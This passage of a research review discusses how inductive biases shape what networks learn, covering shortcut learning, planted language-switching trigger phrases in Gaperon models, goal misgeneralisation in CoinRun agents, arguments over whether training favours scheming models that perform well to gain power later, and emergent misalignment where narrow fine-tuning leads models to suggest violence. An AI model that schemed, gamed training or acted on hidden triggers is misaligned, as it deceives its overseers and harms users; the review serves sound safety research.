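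Suppose the arms are A–B–C–D–E and A–F–G–H–I, and the target is E. The only difficult part is choosing B instead of F, which requires working backwards from E. But in ordinary next-token training, the network is given the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each new one. Once it has B, it can find C by looking up the connection that starts at B, and then find D the same way. It learns this lookup quickly, and most of the answer then provides no signal for learning to work backwards. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that small transformers still chose the arm at random after 100 million training examples, even on graphs of only nine nodes.

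Bachmann and Nagarajan took such failures as evidence that next-token prediction is a poor way to teach planning. Frydenlund disagrees, because small changes let the same kind of network learn the task. One is to hide or replace some of the earlier nodes during training. If B and C are hidden, the network can find D by going back one step from E. If only B is hidden, it has to go back two steps to find C. Finding B takes three steps. The training now includes easier versions of the hard problem, much like the simple terms in a staircase function.

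The network could also learn the task when the list kept each arm's connections in their original order, even though they were mixed with those of other arms. It could also learn when Frydenlund trained it to rank all the remaining nodes on the path above the nodes on other arms, so that each prediction depended on more than the next node. None of these methods worked reliably as the graphs grew.

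The shortcut is only one obstacle. Training only on the choice of B would remove the shortcut, but also the easier subproblems. Hu and colleagues showed that parity can be written as a path-star task in which the network only has to choose the arm. Frydenlund concludes that the network needs examples of the subproblems, and that preventing the shortcut isn't strictly necessary.

### Features that earlier training has made available

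A pretrained network can already detect many features when it starts a new task. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether this determines which features the network uses after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). They considered two factors, extractability and evidence. Extractability is how easily the network can learn to detect a feature, which they measured with prequential coding, the method that Marty and colleagues later used. Evidence is the share of training examples that contain the shortcut feature but not the core feature. In these examples, relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

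The first experiment used a small recurrent network trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always "the number 2 appears". When the core feature was "the number 1 appears", which takes about 290 bits to learn, the network stopped using the shortcut when only 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the core feature was "the first and last numbers are equal", which takes about 398,000 bits, the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

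They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences. In one task, the core feature was whether a word like "ever" appeared where grammar allows it, and the shortcut was whether the sentence contained a negation. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains a negation but is ungrammatical. Across 20 such pairs, the easier the core feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer examples contradicting the shortcut the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it even without contradicting examples.

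Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by training the whole model to detect each feature on its own, so the result fits Marty and colleagues' theory. They point out that the correlations don't establish a causal link. Testing for one would require making a feature more extractable before fine-tuning and checking whether the model then relied on it more.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) comes closer to such a test by varying how much text a model saw in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on examples that fit a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. The models learned to represent grammatical features from fairly little text, but relied on them more than on superficial features only after pretraining on much more. Extra pretraining also changes many other things, so this still doesn't isolate the effect of extractability.

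The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a reward for its output instead of a correct answer to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if a core feature was present and negatively otherwise. When the core feature was a rating above six out of ten, 5% of the examples had to contradict the shortcut before the model stopped following it. With a much less extractable core feature, based on counting spaces, 50% had to. They left out runs in which training failed even on the simplest prompts, so these figures apply only to training that broadly worked.

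### Do new behaviours reuse existing parts?

If earlier training makes a feature easier to learn by supplying parts of its mechanism, the network should use some of the same parts for a new behaviour and for related ones. Two studies looked for these shared parts in Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted a harmless three-word Latin phrase in the pretraining data. When the phrase appears in English text, the model continues in French. Another phrase makes it continue in German.

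In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that cause the switch to French or German. They ran the model on text with a meaningless Latin phrase, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output for the real trigger phrase, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They used a similar test to find the heads that normally carry the language of a text. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the top ten heads from the two tests had between three and six in common, while two random sets of ten would rarely share even one.

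*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French signal through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. Attention heads in early layers combine the parts of the phrase. For much of the second half of the network, linear probes that can tell French from English classify the text as English, but disrupting the signal there prevents the switch. In the last layer, the units after attention turn the signal into a preference for French words, and this step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

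The two results are consistent if the phrase has its own route through the middle of the network but uses the same components as ordinary French near the output. In the 8-billion-weight model, the heads with the clearest overlap for French are in the last few layers, after the layers where the probes fail. The separate route is less certain. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as perpendicular to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English, but they couldn't find a stable direction of that kind in most of the layers where the probes fail. The probes show only that the signal doesn't look like ordinary French.

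The evidence for shared heads is also stronger for German than for French. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the models became clearly worse at predicting German text, both after the phrase and in ordinary German. Switching them off had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had seen so much French that they didn't need the shared heads to produce it.

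This is good evidence that a new behaviour can be easy to learn because the network only has to recognise the phrase and connect it to its existing ability to write French. However, the phrase was in the pretraining data, so the models may have learned it alongside their language abilities. A more direct test of whether existing abilities make a new feature easier to learn would add the phrase after pretraining and compare models with and without good French.

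## Does ease of learning decide which goals and dispositions a model acquires?

Ease of learning affects which goals small game-playing agents acquire, although a small change in the training data can outweigh it. The evidence for language models is more mixed. The best-known argument that training favours harmful goals relies on a measure of simplicity that may not predict well what gradient descent finds.

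### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents from scratch on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

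An agent that runs to the end may hit the coin by accident, so success rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to go for it in tests, and that moving it in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level still learned to collect coins anywhere.

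It's surprising that 2% was enough, because the agents had little to gain from changing their goal. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2% of its reward in such training, and only about 1% if it hits half of the moved coins by accident. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when the levels that distinguish two goals are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can come close to the highest possible average reward. It therefore proposes minimising the worst shortfall in reward on any kind of level instead of maximising the average reward. In its experiments, this made misgeneralisation less common but didn't always prevent it.

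Other proxies are harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a wider region around the corner, the agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

### Which goal was simpler?

Running right probably takes less computation than pursuing the coin. An agent can run right without detecting the coin, but to pursue it, the agent has to find the coin on the screen, compare its position with its own and sometimes turn back. Running right is also simpler when measured by input complexity. In training, "the goal is to the right" is true of every screen, so it depends on no pixels, while "the coin is to the left of the agent" depends on two small patterns, the coin and the agent, that can appear in many places.

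The two kinds of complexity agree here, so the experiment can't show which one matters. It also can't separate simplicity from how often a goal is useful. The screen shows only part of the level, so the coin is out of sight most of the time, while "go right" is useful at every step. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are simpler or that give more frequent guidance, but they measured neither property. One could test this by training agents on versions of the game where only one goal works and comparing how long each goal takes to learn.

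An agent may not have a single goal. These agents had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward, and the two parts learned different substitutes for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal wasn't to reach the wall. But the critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to its predictions.

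### Goals that persist from earlier training

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small convolutional agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. But in these tests, shape generally affected the choice more than colour did, with crosses having the strongest effect and black the weakest. Apparently neither colour nor shape is easier to learn in general, and the result depends on the particular objects and training.

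Most of these agents had learned two goals in succession, for 3 million steps each. Features of the first goal still attracted them after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' attraction to it grew stronger and they learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would value rings less than if its first goal had been a black cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, since an agent that already heads for red objects gets its reward without learning anything about rings.

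The order of training can therefore change the final goal, so a goal's simplicity isn't enough to predict whether an agent will acquire it. The agents' preferences were still fairly coherent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores.

### The argument that harmful goals are simpler

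A model is scheming if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability of this at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme. One argument for expecting it is about simplicity. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

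1. Suppose training is so varied that a model can perform well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Substitutes such as "go right" no longer work.
2. A model with the intended goal and a model that schemes then behave identically in training. The data can't decide between them, so the inductive bias must.
3. Divide a model into its knowledge of the world, its procedure for working out how to reach a goal, and the goal itself. All the candidates need much the same knowledge and procedure, so they differ mainly in the goal.
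4. A model with the intended goal has to specify everything the developers want. A model that aims to do whatever they want has to specify how to identify their wishes. But a schemer can have any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, because any such goal gives it a reason to perform well in training.
5. The more complicated the developers' wishes are, the greater the schemer's advantage. If gradient descent favours simple models, it will eventually favour schemers.

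Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm, so step 4 compares program lengths. Step 5 is about what gradient descent finds, which depends on how complex a mechanism is and how hard it is to reach. The argument needs a reason to think that gradient descent finds shorter programs more easily, and PARITY is a counterexample because it has a short program but is hard to learn.

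*Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, distinguishes program length from the number of weights a network uses. Carlsmith prefers to count weights, because a mechanism that uses fewer leaves more for other purposes. Counted this way, the schemer's advantage may be tiny. By step 1, every candidate already has a concept of what the developers want, so its goal only needs a link to that concept. If a model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. With one weight per bit, a simpler goal saves about 50 weights out of perhaps a trillion.

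However, the share of weights may be the wrong comparison. If each extra bit halves the probability that training produces a function, as it roughly does for networks with random weights, then 50 extra bits make the function 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, times less likely. Hubinger, who also measures the disadvantage in bits, considers 10 bits manageable and 10,000 much worse, but doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

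Extra weights could also easily cancel an advantage of 50 bits. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to stop, which may take more weights. A single unit in a large model can have thousands of them, so if step 3 is even slightly wrong, the schemer could be the more complex model. Hubinger agrees that a schemer needs more computation each time it runs, but expects this to matter less than simplicity, because choosing the smallest network that fits the data tends to produce poor generalisation.

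The argument also implies that if gradient descent strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with a goal such as maximising hydrogen, which never came up in training. That would be odd, and Carlsmith doubts it would happen. Concepts used often in training might become simpler for the model to pursue, which would make hydrogen a less likely goal, but this would also favour the intended goal, which is one of those concepts.

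Hubinger also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the length of the goal. Early in training, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. Once the model understands how training works, turning one of these substitutes into a long-term goal would immediately improve its performance, because it would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards. Hubinger argues that this is a smaller change than replacing the substitute with the intended goal. This version is rightly about how easy a mechanism is to reach, but nobody has measured the size of either change in a real network.

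### Objections to counting goals

A related argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would not. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. The number of functions that fit all 992 sums has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get new sums wrong, yet networks trained on the 992 sums get new ones right.

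Hubinger and others answered in the comments that we should count weight settings instead of functions. That count favours simple functions, so it correctly predicts that networks generalise. This defends counting as a method, but the conclusion about scheming remains unsupported until someone shows that more weight settings produce schemers than produce honest models.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with an old puzzle. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random. A "random" line has no meaning until we specify how we choose it, and neither does a "random" goal.

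Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. They argue that a network could give the right answers in training and always answer 0 elsewhere, and that "always 0" is simpler than addition. This parody is weaker, because such a network would have to store which 992 sums it had seen. That takes about 18,000 bits, which makes the network's total description much longer than the rule for addition. But the parody shows the risk of comparing only one part of a model, as Hubinger's step 3 does.

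Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a separate part that holds a goal, since training a whole network for its task usually works better than combining reusable parts. They also argue that the bias towards low frequencies works against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. The second argument is suggestive at best. Language models routinely change their answers because of a single word such as "not", so the bias doesn't prevent sharp changes that training rewards, although training wouldn't reward a schemer's switch. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less, which seems too confident given how little anyone knows about the inductive biases of large models.

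### Do the data matter more?

Belrose and Pope suggest predicting a model's goals from the behaviour in its training data rather than from how simple the possible goals are. The CoinRun results partly support this, since changing 2% of the levels largely changed the goal the model learned.

But the result also depended on inductive bias. An agent could have fitted the new training levels with a rule such as "go for the coin in levels like these few, and otherwise run to the end". A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that there are astronomically many such rules, all more complicated than "get the coin". The agents mostly learned to get the coin, so a preference for simplicity seems to have helped the designers once the data ruled out the simplest wrong goal. The data determine which goals fit, and inductive bias selects among them, so there is no general answer to which matters more.

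### When a simpler goal fits slightly worse

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how training could produce the wrong goal even if the data specify the right one perfectly. The argument uses the free energy of singular learning theory, by which a Bayesian learner prefers a simple, slightly inaccurate solution until it has enough data. Simplicity here means a low local learning coefficient, so the argument is about the complexity of the mechanism.

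They apply it to human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A model could learn a rule of thumb that fails only in unusual cases. Because those cases are rare, the rule of thumb has only a slightly higher average loss, so a learner may need a lot of data to abandon it. If the gap in loss in the earlier free energy example were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the switch would take about 530,000 examples instead of 43,000.

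Unlike a schemer, this model makes mistakes in training, so more examples would eventually correct it. Examples of the unusual cases would help most, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, because compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

The theory describes Bayesian learners, and there is limited evidence that gradient descent behaves similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and later a more complex one. The simple solution generalised, while the complex one memorised the training tasks, so the experiment supports the predicted order without suggesting that simpler solutions are worse. It's also unclear how much more complex good values would be for a pretrained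 language model, which already has concepts such as honesty.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models provide a more direct test of whether some dispositions are easier to acquire than others. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example suggesting violence as a way to make quick money (recounted in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

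One explanation is that the broad disposition is easier to learn. "Give bad advice" and "give bad advice about money" fit a dataset of bad financial advice equally well, but the narrow rule has an extra condition. The pretrained model may also be able to produce generally harmful text already, so fine-tuning only has to make such text more likely. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability.

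Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. No schedule clearly improved behaviour on other topics at the same or a lower training loss. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the worse it behaved on other topics. This is consistent with the narrow solution being hard to find, but changing the learning rate is a weak way to search for it.

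They also found that the effect depends on the model before fine-tuning. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers to that question later became. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training questions and unrelated questions in similar directions. The shifts were more similar when the two sets of activations had overlapped beforehand. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that fine-tuning mostly draws on what the model has already learned.

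One of their results fits that idea less well. They fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. A model can't learn to give bad advice from good answers, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning weakening the model's earlier safety training. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues provides evidence against this explanation. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same questions, and these models showed almost no broad misalignment.

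In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how robust the effect is by training a Qwen model with 14 billion weights alternately on bad and good financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment, and about 40 good examples then seemed enough to reverse it. Further bad examples failed to bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and bad examples could misalign the model again. Response length therefore explains much of the apparent recovery, but not why the model became misaligned in the first place.

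In one of their set-ups, fine-tuning could only make a rank-1 change to a weight matrix. Such a change adds one fixed direction to the output, in proportion to how strongly the input matches another direction. So a very small change can be enough to produce broad misalignment. But a change of the same size might also be enough for the narrow rule, if the input direction represented financial topics. If so, the size of the change would not explain why the broad rule is easier to find.

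It's also doubtful that there is a single broad trait. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on the 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, it seems more accurate to say that several broad changes are easier to acquire than a strictly narrow one, and that the model and the data affect which of them is acquired. The comparison by Soligo and colleagues is the most direct evidence for even this weaker claim, and researchers still disagree about the cause.
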